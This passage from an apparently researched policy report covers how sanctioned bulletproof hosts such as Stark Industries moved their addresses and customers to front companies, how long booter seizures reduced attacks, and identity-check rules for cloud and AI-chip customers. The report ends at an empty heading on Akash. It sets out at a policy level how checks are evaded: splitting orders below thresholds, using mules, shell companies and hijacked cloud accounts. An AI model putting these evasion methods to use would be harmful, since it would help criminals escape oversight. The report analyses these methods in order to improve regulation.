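By then, four months had passed since the addresses began to move. Governments had also imposed their sanctions at different times. Britain added Aeza Group to its Russia sanctions only on 19 November, according to Cyprus Mail's *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links* (2025). For more than four months after the July listing, British suppliers could apparently deal with the parent company without breaching British sanctions, even though the National Crime Agency had worked with the Treasury on that listing.

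On the same day in November, the three governments sanctioned Media Land, its sister company ML.Cloud and several people, including its head, Alexander Volosovik. In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, the head of the agency's cybercrime unit predicted that the sanctions would make it harder for criminals to plan, launch and profit from their schemes. The results so far are modest. Seven months after the sanctions, most of the domains that Intel 471 had linked to Volosovik's fast-flux service were still active. Most of the companies that rented him addresses for the service probably did not know that he was under sanctions.

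The Russian authorities have disrupted the people behind these hosts more directly. Volosovik was placed under house arrest, and before the United States sanctioned Aeza, Russian police had arrested two of its owners for hosting BlackSprut, a Russian drug market. The Aeza arrests fit Kropotov and colleagues' finding that some Russian hosts accept crime as long as it does not harm Russians. But arresting the two owners did not close the company either, because the third owner ran it in their absence.

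### How Stark Industries prepared

Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, founded Stark Industries in Britain on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) describes Stark as a front that sold the services of the brothers' Moldovan company, PQ.Hosting, under another name. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16), which floods websites with traffic, used Stark heavily, as did the criminal group FIN7. On 20 May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark and both brothers for enabling cyberattacks and disinformation by the Russian state.

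Recorded Future, a security company, reconstructed the preparations mainly from the public database of RIPE NCC, the European registry.

| Date in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 18 February | UFO Hosting registers as a company in Russia |
| 13 April | Stark transfers most of the address ranges that UFO Hosting will use |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports, from a leaked EU document, that the brothers are about to face sanctions |
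| 13–16 May | PQ Hosting Plus, a Moldovan company, opens a registry account and takes over Stark's main network number, AS44477 |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and the brothers |
| 28–29 May | WorkTitans, a Dutch company, appears in the registry. PQ.Hosting renames itself THE.Hosting, and address ranges start moving to WorkTitans |
| 23–24 June | WorkTitans opens its own registry account and obtains a new network number, AS209847 |

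The leak gave the owners twelve days' notice, and they moved their main network number four days before the EU imposed sanctions. But Stark had moved the Russian addresses almost a month before the leak, so the leak can't explain that move. Recorded Future suspects that the owners expected sanctions as early as April. The registry doesn't show why the addresses were moved, and the owners may also have had another reason to separate the Russian part of the business.

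KrebsOnSecurity (2026) names PQ.Hosting among the parties the EU sanctioned, but Recorded Future, which reproduces the details of the entries, says the EU mentioned the company without sanctioning it. If Recorded Future is right, the omission gave suppliers an excuse to keep dealing with PQ.Hosting. That excuse may have been weak, because a supplier who provided servers to a company the brothers still controlled could have been making resources available to them indirectly.

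WorkTitans was an odd buyer for a hosting business. It presented itself as a recruitment agency, and the vacancy search on its website did not work. Recorded Future also found the same email address in the registry credentials of PQ Hosting Plus, UFO Hosting and WorkTitans. The email address belonged to a Russian network operator linked to a company that sells registration services to other hosts, so the three companies might have shared an owner or only hired the same contractor. The transfers of Stark's IP addresses are stronger evidence of a connection, since ranges moved directly from Stark to UFO Hosting, and from Stark through PQ Hosting Plus to WorkTitans.

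The sanctions also did not cover one of Stark's two main internet connections, which ran through MIRhosting, a Dutch provider founded by Andrey Nesterenko, a Russian living in the Netherlands. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) found in September that the sanctions had done little to stop Stark from rebranding and moving its assets to companies controlled by its original hosting providers. At that time, WorkTitans connected to the rest of the internet solely through MIRhosting, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

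### Evidence that the customers moved too

Registry records can't show whether Stark's customers moved along with its addresses. GreyNoise, a security company, runs sensors that log machines scanning the internet, often for systems to break into. The sensors recorded the most activity from Stark's old network, AS44477, between 18 August and 15 September 2025. That activity fell sharply in the week of 20 October and had almost ended by 10 November. Activity from WorkTitans' AS209847 began rising on 25 August and continued after the decline of AS44477.

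GreyNoise found that the two networks did almost identical kinds of scanning, and small technical details in their connections suggested similar machines and operating systems. Of the 35 VPN services GreyNoise had seen on the old network, 24 also appeared on the new one, along with nine that GreyNoise had not seen on the old one. The overlap suggests that most of these customers, or at least the software they used, moved across. It can't establish who owned WorkTitans, because a genuine buyer would also have inherited the customers.

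ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* describes the same shift using the company's own sensors, which first recorded AS209847 on 5 August 2025 and counted more than two million scanning sessions a month from it in November and December. Both companies sell security data, but they collected their data separately and agree on the timing. The old network kept operating for months after the EU listing, so the owners were evidently under little pressure to abandon it quickly.

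### The Dutch arrests

On 18 May 2026, nearly a year after the listing, the Dutch fiscal investigation service FIOD arrested Nesterenko and Youssef Zinad, the owner of WorkTitans, on suspicion of breaking sanctions law. Investigators searched three businesses and two data centres and seized more than 800 servers, as well as laptops, phones and records. FIOD believes that WorkTitans was a front for the sanctioned parties and that Nesterenko's company kept the servers connected, according to Help Net Security.

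The newspaper de Volkskrant, which had been investigating the companies, reported that they supplied the networks used most in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies between 13 and 19 November 2025, the week of Denmark's municipal elections. The suspected offence, however, is dealing with sanctioned persons, which could be easier to prove than aiding the attacks. In the Cyberbunker case, German prosecutors failed to show what the defendants knew about particular crimes. The Dutch prosecutors could succeed by showing that the suspects supplied a business that still belonged to the Neculiti brothers or benefited them.

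Nesterenko denies wrongdoing. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the move to THE.Hosting was not meant to evade sanctions, and that WorkTitans had received the hardware and customers before the sanctions took effect. WorkTitans first appeared in the registry records eight days after the sanctions listing. But a company can sell machines and customer contracts before anyone updates the address records, so the dates don't disprove his account. Even an early sale would help him only if it was genuine and the brothers no longer profited.

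He also says he stopped working with the brothers when the sanctions came in. The Insider's *Нидерланды изъяли 800 серверов у компаний, помогавших пророссийским хакерам*, citing Bloomberg, reports that he had confirmed working with one of them earlier. Zinad has not answered requests for comment. Nesterenko describes him as an outside business contact, never an employee. But Nesterenko had previously told KrebsOnSecurity that Zinad was on MIRhosting's legal team, and Zinad had a company email address. The relationship between the two men matters because KrebsOnSecurity had identified both as controlling WorkTitans, whereas FIOD describes Zinad as its director and sole indirect shareholder.

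MIRhosting said its preliminary inquiry had found no sign that anyone used its services to influence the Danish elections. It said it had seen no unusual traffic and had received no complaints before the newspaper's report. The absence of unusual traffic is some evidence against large attacks launched from its network, but little evidence against a small server that only coordinated them. The company paused its services to WorkTitans while it investigated.

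Investigators questioned and released both men, who remained suspects, according to CNews' *Власти Нидерландов конфисковали 800 серверов у компании с предположительно российскими корнями* (2026). There seem to be no public reports of a trial or verdict, so no court has yet tested FIOD's view of the companies.

Customers of THE.Hosting received a message that the data on the seized servers was permanently lost. But its network, AS209847, kept operating after the raid. ELLIO's sensors recorded about 20 scanning addresses from the network on the day of the seizure, 28 the next day and 32 the day after. On 26 May it was still announcing 484 blocks of addresses. About a third of the ranges that ELLIO had seen in use over the previous 90 days had disappeared from the internet, and none had reappeared under another network number. ELLIO concluded that the operation had shrunk but not relocated.

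Some of its servers were probably outside the Netherlands. Recorded Future's August 2025 list placed the network's address ranges in Latvia, Portugal and Bosnia and Herzegovina, though such location data can be wrong. MIRhosting's pause should also have cut off the network if MIRhosting was still its only connection. The addresses remained reachable, which suggests that another carrier had taken over or that the pause did not cover everything. ELLIO warns that some of the scanning may have come from a separate customer, so the continued scanning doesn't prove that NoName057(16) was still active.

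### Disconnecting a host and withdrawing its numbers

A host in Russia needs foreign networks to reach most of its victims. It announces its addresses to neighbouring networks, which pass the announcements on so that other networks can route traffic to it. If every neighbour stops accepting the announcements, the servers keep running but outsiders cannot reach them. If only one stops, traffic normally shifts to another within minutes. WorkTitans listed ten networks in its registry record with which it intended to exchange traffic, so even a host that relies on one carrier may already have plans to connect to others.

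Many carriers are reluctant to disconnect a paying customer. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* argues that upstream providers often intervene only when the law requires it, and that network neutrality has become an excuse for inaction. The case for neutrality is that a carrier cannot see what its traffic contains and may cut off lawful customers if it acts on a mistaken accusation. A carrier that yields to informal pressure over malware might also yield when a government wants to silence a newspaper. A sanctions listing gives the carrier a firmer reason to act, because it names the customer and the carrier can be punished for continuing to serve them.

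Public exposure alone doesn't seem to stop these hosts. Interisle's *DROP These Hosting Networks Before They Get the Drop on You* reports significant criminal activity on two Russian networks, Prospero and Proton66, even though researchers had publicly exposed both. Sudden disconnection can hurt innocent customers. CNews' *Европа нанесла удар по российским хостинг-провайдерам и VPN* (2026) reports that the data centre company nLighten cut power without warning on 2 June 2026, affecting several Russian hosts and VPN services. Russians trying to read blocked news sites can use VPNs, as can criminals.

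A regional registry can refuse to record a transfer, close a member's account or withdraw the member's AS number and IP addresses. Routers can forward traffic without the registry's approval, so a withdrawal works only if other networks check the registry's records and reject route announcements that don't match them. The host can also get replacement numbers or addresses within days, as Aeza's alleged front company seems to have done.

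Recorded Future thinks sanctions on a host like Stark cannot work unless RIPE NCC intervenes, because the owners can otherwise hand the same addresses to one company after another. Freezing Stark's records on the day it was sanctioned would have been too late, because AS44477 had already belonged to PQ Hosting Plus for four days. To stop the transfer, RIPE NCC would have had to act on a leaked draft. It could instead have investigated afterwards whether the new holder was a front, but a registry has less power than the police to obtain evidence.

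Counting the bulletproof hosts that have lost their AS numbers would be a poor measure of success. AS44477 announced no addresses by 26 May 2026, so it would count as a number taken out of use, but the scanning had moved to AS209847 months before. The count also wouldn't show whether a registry withdrew a number, carriers cut it off or the host abandoned it. To measure disruption, researchers would need to know how many customers went offline, for how long, and whether they committed fewer crimes afterwards. Silent Push describes a worldwide surge in bulletproof hosts despite growing pressure from sanctions.

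### How long does disruption last?

In November 2008, carriers disconnected McColo, a California company that hosted the control servers for several of the largest spam-sending botnets. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds, according to estimates by filtering companies at the time. By the following spring, spam measured by Google's filtering service had returned to about its earlier level. The computers that sent the spam were still infected, and criminals could find new control servers or infect more machines. The fall was so large because McColo hosted so much of the trade, which few hosts do now.

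The best recent measurements come from the neighbouring market for "booters", websites that flood a victim's server or home connection with traffic for a subscription starting at a few dollars. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied police action against them in *Assessing the Aftermath*. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in December. Britain's National Crime Agency also ran fake booters that warned people who tried to register.

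The researchers were working with the police, so they could count visitors to the seized sites by redirecting them to a page of their own. They estimated traffic to other booters using a commercial web-analytics service. They measured attacks using four sources covering the two years to June 2023. Two were networks of honeypots, decoy machines that attackers mistake for ones they can exploit. The others were alerts from customers of the security company Netscout and the weekly totals that booters publish for their own attacks.

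Attacks rise and fall for many reasons, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to each set of weekly counts. They used it to estimate how many attacks to expect from the long-term trend and the time of year, and to test whether attacks fell below that number in the weeks after a seizure. In the first honeypot network, the coefficient for the December seizures was −0.50. In this type of model, that multiplies the expected number by e<sup>−0.50</sup>, or about 0.61, a fall of 39 per cent. The table converts the other coefficients and their margins of error in the same way.

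| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the December seizures | Fall compared with the expected level | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| Netscout, attacks using the UDP protocol | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4% to 26% |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5% to 20% |

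Vu and colleagues put the fall in attacks at 20 to 40 per cent. Attacks dropped in all four sources, but the intervals are wide. Two of the sources also recorded a significant fall around Christmas 2021, when there had been no comparable seizures, so the researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound. The effect appeared in attacks using UDP, a protocol that booters commonly exploit, but Netscout's data showed no significant change in attacks using TCP.

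Attack numbers recovered within about six weeks. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, typically in less than two days. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect on attacks in any data source. They may still have had a modest effect, since the AmpPot estimate was a 33 per cent fall, with a range from a 58 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise.

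The seizures did lasting damage to many individual businesses. Twenty-three booters stayed closed, and some of their operators advertised their source code or looked for other work. Booters that returned under new names attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than their old sites. But total attacks recovered, perhaps because customers found new booters or other ways to attack. Two booters that accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks survived both rounds, so the study did not test the effect of removing them too.

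A bulletproof host would probably take longer to rebuild than a booter. Police mostly seized domain names from booters, which could register new ones within minutes and point them to the same sites. Virtualine lost most of its servers as well as its main domain, according to CNews, and servers are harder to replace. A host that loses its network connections may also need new carriers and addresses. If its margins are as thin as MaxiDed's, the cost alone could keep it from rebuilding, unless its owners have other income.

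A host's customers may recover faster than the host does. Vu and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the internet addresses that visited seized booter sites visited only one, and that very few visitors hid their location, which suggests unskilled users. A ransomware group has more at stake and can keep spare servers with several companies, as Funnull did with its cloud accounts. It may lose only a few hours when a host disappears, while a small spammer may give up or spend weeks looking for another. How long a host stays offline is therefore only a rough measure of how much crime its disconnection prevents.

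The two markets also overlap, because booters need servers and many of their attacks depend on hosts that permit forged source addresses. German police seized one host that served booters in late March 2023, between the two rounds. Attack numbers had already recovered by then, and Vu and colleagues did not estimate that seizure's effect separately. Their six-week figure comes from a market where suppliers can return easily and demand persists. Hosting shares both features to some degree, but the figure is not a reliable forecast of how long the next sanctioned host will take to recover. Stark needed no recovery period after its listing, while THE.Hosting was still missing a third of its recently used address ranges eight days after the raid.

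## What must a cloud provider know about its customers by law, and would stricter checks work?

Unlike banks, hosts in many countries can rent out a server without asking who the customer is. In January 2024 the United States proposed making American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but it appears never to have finalised the rule. India has required hosts to keep records of their customers' identities since 2022. In November 2026 the United States began requiring suppliers of advanced AI chips to ask who rents those chips abroad, but only for very large quantities. Stricter checks would probably work best on customers who need a huge amount of computing, because they have few places to get it. They would do much less to stop someone who needs only one cheap server and can rent it under another person's name.

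### What the law requires of banks and not of hosts

When Egan and Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* in 2023, American cloud providers had no duty to verify anyone's identity, even when a customer was renting the most advanced AI chips. American banks have had to know their customers for decades. Under the duties the paper lists, a bank must identify its customers and the beneficial owners of companies, look harder at riskier customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government.

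Two European laws require identity checks for some online services, but neither imposes a similar duty on a company that only rents out servers. The Digital Services Act makes online marketplaces identify the traders who sell on them, and a cybersecurity directive known as NIS2 requires verification of who registers a domain name.

A host may therefore know a customer's real name only because of how the customer paid. If someone rents a $25 virtual server with a bank card, the law required the bank that issued the card to verify the cardholder. The payment company had to check the host, which is its own client. The host may compare the billing address with the card to avoid losing money to fraud, but no law makes it ask whether the cardholder is the person who will use the server. If the customer pays from an unhosted wallet, there is no bank check, and the host doesn't have to do its own.

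Very large customers usually negotiate with a sales team, and Egan and Heim think cloud providers may already investigate them to make sure they can pay. American hosts also have an indirect legal reason to ask for names, since they can face penalties for dealing with a sanctioned person even by mistake. But comparing an unverified name with a sanctions list catches only people who give their real names.

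The history of banking regulation suggests what might happen if hosts had the same duties as banks. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and both reports and evasion rose sharply. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money across days or accounts to stay below that figure. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

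### The proposed American rule for cloud customers

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, because foreign hackers were renting servers in the United States and moving on before investigators could get the records. The department published its proposal on 29 January 2024. The proposal also implemented parts of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI.

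According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*, the proposed rule would apply to any American person or company offering computing on which customers can run software of their choice, including virtual and dedicated servers. The definition has no minimum size, so it would cover a small host as well as Amazon.

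Each provider would need a customer identification programme. The 2021 order lists the records the government wanted, including a foreign customer's name, address, email address and telephone number. The list also covers the source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet address, and the internet address and time of each login. Although the rule concerns foreign customers, a provider would have to ask every customer enough to find out who was foreign, because a hacker abroad could otherwise claim to live in the United States.

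The proposal would also make providers responsible for their foreign resellers, which would have to run the same checks. The Commerce Department could restrict cloud services to particular people or countries linked to cyberattacks. It could also exempt a provider from the identity checks if the provider had a good enough programme for deterring abuse. An exempt provider could rely on spotting suspicious behaviour instead of collecting documents.

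A separate duty in the American proposal would have required providers to report any foreign customer's transaction that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The duty would have applied only if the provider had "knowledge", but Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* points out that this included awareness of a high probability, which the government could infer from wilful blindness. A provider would therefore have had less to gain from ignorance than Cyberbunker's staff, who avoided convictions for aiding their customers' crimes because prosecutors couldn't prove they knew enough about those crimes.

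The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment. The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the rule since. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks are based on Trump's own 2021 order, so a future administration could probably still finish that part of the rule.

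### Renting advanced chips from abroad

A separate set of American rules concerns who may use the most powerful AI chips. Since October 2022, American companies have generally needed a licence to sell these chips to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in another country, such as Malaysia.

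The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over such rentals. A version introduced in September 2024 stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new one in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would not require any particular check on customers. BIS would decide later which chips and countries to control, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the policy institute IAPS supports the idea but thinks the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

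The Senate had still not passed the bill by mid-November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that both parties were pushing to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. One of the proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

BIS acted before Congress did, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access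 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

The rule makes suppliers check data centres, which must then check their own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the supplier should obtain records of the data centre's identity checks, including who directly or indirectly owns its customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers renting through an intermediary, so a data centre may have to find out who its customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle data centres to that information.

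This gives the United States some control over foreign hosts it could not easily inspect. An American fine may not deter a data centre operator in Singapore, but the operator needs a supply of chips. BIS had already used a similar method in China itself, where a January rule in the Federal Register (2026) made "rigorous" customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition for some chip sales.

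According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, which cites CNBC, Nvidia has gone further on its own and will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half their graphics processors to Chinese firms. Reuters could not verify the CNBC report (*Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*, 2026). The figure is plausible, though, because BIS already required a licence where a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

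The new rule may not survive a legal challenge in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control rentals. The rule also does little about ordinary cybercrime, because it concerns where a customer's parent company is based, and a ransomware group that rents eight chips is far below the threshold. Its licensing requirement does not cover data centres in the United States, so for now American law requires more customer checks from a large data centre in Malaysia than from a host in Texas.

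### India's rule for every host

India's rule is much broader. In April 2022 its national Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, ordered data centres, virtual server hosts, cloud companies and VPN services to record each customer's validated name, address and telephone number, ownership structure and stated purpose. They must also record the dates of hire, the internet addresses assigned to the customer, and the email and internet address used to sign up. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

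The Indian rule has no threshold and covers both domestic and foreign customers, so it applies even to someone who rents the cheapest virtual server for a month. An anonymous host that followed it would have customer data to hand over when ordered to. The record of assigned addresses would also let investigators connect an old attack to whoever had the server at the time. How useful this is depends on what counts as validation, since a host might accept a copy of a stolen identity card, which wouldn't help the police.

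In the most visible response to the rule, the VPN companies ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from India in 2022 rather than keep customers' names. ExpressVPN and Surfshark continued to offer Indian internet addresses from servers in other countries. These departures don't show whether the rule reduced crime. That would require figures on how often the recorded names led police to a suspect, and on whether criminals who used to rent servers in India stopped or went elsewhere.

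### Identity checks for very large AI customers

Egan and Heim proposed a scheme for a much smaller group of customers, in which American cloud providers would identify anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier AI model. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the amount used for the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time.

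Providers could estimate a customer's total computing from the chip-hours in billing records, because an H100 can perform a known maximum number of calculations per hour. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If the customer reaches the threshold without having passed the identity check, the provider should cut off access.

The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also need the full names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. It would check these details against official registries and ask for a general description of the project. If the customer planned to rent the computing on to others, the provider would look into those customers where relevant. The checks are partly meant to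 confirm that a legitimate legal entity, and not an AI system acting by itself, is behind the order.

The government would define high-risk profiles, and providers would report to it only the large customers that matched one. A customer might match because it was on a sanctions list, had unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern, or wanted far more computing than the leading models use. Providers would also watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training when the customer had said it would only run finished models.

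*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, proposes four roles for providers: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying who customers are and what kind of work they are doing, and enforcing rules by refusing or limiting access. The paper treats the 2024 US proposal as a first step and recommends extending it to domestic customers at the frontier of AI. Its case for verification is similar to Egan and Heim's earlier one, but the agreement is weak corroboration because both of them worked on this paper too.

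The threshold is hard to maintain. Egan and Heim expected the computing used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. That is an 8- to 64-fold increase over three years, so a threshold fixed in 2023 would soon cover many more customers. Raising the threshold would keep that number small, but developers also learn to get the same results with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose using tests of models' capabilities to decide when to lower the threshold.

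The American, Indian and proposed schemes differ mainly in whom they cover.

| Scheme | Customers to identify | Minimum size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal, 2024 | Foreign customers of American providers and their foreign resellers | None for identity checks | Apparently never finalised |
| US chip rule, 2026 | Customers of foreign data centres that use covered chips, to find restricted companies | Licence needed above roughly 750 H100 chips | In force |
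| India, 2022 | All customers of hosts and VPN services | None | In force |
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Customers who could train a frontier model | Roughly the computing used for GPT-4 | Proposal |

Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would miss some dangerous models that need far less computing. It also leaves out inference, so it would not identify someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model on rented machines. They suggest giving every cloud customer a light check under the 2021 order and reserving the full investigation for the largest.

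### Splitting an order between providers

A threshold gives customers a reason to split their orders, much as the $10,000 limit gave bank customers a reason to split their transactions. Suppose a country requires identity checks above 10 million chip-hours. A company that needs 12 million, enough to run 5,000 chips for 100 days, could order 4 million from each of three providers. Each provider would see an order at 40 per cent of the threshold, too low to trigger even the first warning.

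The providers could catch this by comparing their customer lists, but the result depends on how carefully the buyer had separated the orders.

| How the company splits the order | What the providers could find by comparing records |
|---|---|
| Three accounts in its own name | The same tax number, and a total of 12 million chip-hours |
| Three shell companies with one owner | The shared owner, if all three providers had verified ownership |
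| Three companies with different owners on paper | No match between owners, though perhaps the same payer or login address |
| Three accounts hijacked from real companies | Three genuine customers with nothing in common |

Even the first two rows require providers to already hold identity data on customers below the threshold. If providers start checking only at 10 million chip-hours, they will have three unverified names to compare. This is a good argument for the combined scheme, or at least for starting checks well below the threshold.

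Providers might hesitate to share customer lists with competitors, and American antitrust law may restrict such sharing. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. They note that American antitrust authorities have already accepted properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats. Providers could instead send their figures to a regulator to add up, but the regulator would then hold a sensitive list of who is building what.

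Splitting the work also makes training harder. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, so developers prefer to keep them in one place with fast connections. A company could avoid this problem by using one provider after another, saving the partly trained model each time and continuing elsewhere. Moving would take time and money, but possibly not enough to deter a well-funded buyer.

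The November 2026 rule deals with some splitting by adding up computing power across "linked" data centres, which share resources or work. Three sites with 500 H100 chips each would provide about 8 million units apiece, below the limit of 12 million. If they were linked and served a restricted company, the total would be 24 million and the supplier would need a licence. But the rule measures the computing power a customer can use at once, while Egan and Heim would count the total over time. A restricted company could rent 700 chips for three years and stay under the American limit.

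None of this matters to a phisher or a small ransomware group, which may need only a few ordinary servers. To be useful against them, a rule would have to make providers identify customers from the first server they rent.

### Ways around an identity check

Criminals already rent servers under false names, as APT35 did, or through account mules, as Funnull's operators did. Requiring a document and a payment from a matching bank account would have stopped a purely invented customer, such as the one Alrwais and colleagues used to rent servers in their experiment. These checks would not stop a mule, who is a real person with real documents, but they would give police somebody to question, and recruiting mules costs money.

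Companies can act as fronts in the same way. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American rule requiring companies to report their beneficial owners, which took effect in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers can no longer rely on those reports to show who owns an American company. Egan and Heim also suggest that officials could investigate large customers themselves. This might be practical for a few dozen AI developers, but no government could do it for every company that rents a virtual server.

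Investigating even a large, visible company can take years. According to NPR, US officials began investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, in 2024 over possible export violations. By June 2025 Nvidia had placed it on a "no sell" list. Lau and colleagues report that the company had faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China, and that the Commerce Department added it to its export blacklist only on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

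Resellers create another gap. The 2024 proposal would cover foreign resellers that had "established a formal business relationship" with an American provider. Most of MaxiDed's merchants seem to have bought servers as ordinary retail customers, so the foreign ones among them would not have counted as resellers under the proposal. The provider would have verified the merchant and perhaps never learned that somebody else was using the server. It could ask customers whether they planned to resell, but a merchant working for a bulletproof host would presumably say no. A better clue might be an account whose servers are repeatedly used by unrelated people for unrelated abuses.

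A thief can avoid the identity check by stealing a company's password or access key and starting new servers from its cloud account, which the provider has already verified. The company gets the bill, and investigators who ask for the customer's identity get the victim's name. Stricter identity checks could make this worse by making stolen accounts more valuable. Providers would need other protections, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, limiting sudden increases in spending, and asking about unusual activity. The last two also help against mules, because they apply to what an account does after the provider has approved it.

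Customers can also go to another country. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since AI developers might otherwise move somewhere with less oversight. The United States has an advantage in overseeing the largest customers, because American companies supply the leading chips and run many of the biggest data centres. It has much less influence over ordinary servers, which thousands of companies rent out around the world. Banks had the same problem, so governments set international standards through the Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989. It publishes a list of countries with weak controls so that banks elsewhere can treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Internet providers could treat hosts in a similar way, but the closest thing they have is the voluntary code that CISA and its partners proposed in 2025.

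These problems would make an identity rule less effective, but not useless. A criminal who has to find mules, steal accounts or use a host in another country spends more and makes more mistakes. If the rule pushed criminals onto a few permissive hosts, those hosts would also be easier to block. But MaxiDed's customers already paid extra for servers that allowed abuse, so many criminals could evidently afford a somewhat higher price.

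### The cost to small hosts and lawful customers

Identity checks are expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect their scheme to cost little because it would affect only a few customers of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. That reasoning doesn't apply to a rule like India's, which covers every host.

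Suppose a small host makes $2.50 a month in profit on a $25 virtual server, and a customer stays for three months. A $2.50 identity check would take a third of the host's $7.50 profit. A large cloud company can spread the cost over years of business, and its automated checks will probably cost less. The rule could therefore push customers towards the largest providers. A government could reduce the cost by accepting a verified bank payment as proof of identity, as the Dutch ministry's study suggests for a customer's first payment. But this would exclude people without bank accounts and those with good reason not to leave a payment record.

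Some lawful customers, such as an exiled journalist, need anonymity for their safety. Under India's rule, a host would have to keep her name on file for five years after she closed her account, which gives an intruder a long time to steal it. Governments could shorten this period and require a court order for access. They could also let an independent company verify the journalist and give the host only a code, so that an intruder would have to break into both companies to identify her. None of these measures would protect her from a government that controls the courts.

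The conflict depends heavily on where a government sets the threshold. Egan and Heim's scheme would affect neither the journalist nor a phisher, because neither needs $50 million worth of computing. A rule strict enough to identify the phisher would also identify the journalist, since both may rent the same kind of $25 server and the host can't tell them apart from their orders.

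## How do decentralized GPU markets work, and do they ask who is renting?

Some decentralized GPU markets check who their customers are and others don't, and the checks can differ within one market depending on how a customer reaches it. Akash records rentals on a blockchain under account addresses, and its published procedure doesn't require a name. But its main website requires a login and a credit card. Dispersed (2026), a market on the Render network, requires customers to give their legal name and home address. Finding a machine can be harder than getting past the checks. *Akash Network*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes waiting hours for a graphics processor and never getting one.

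### One rental on Akash

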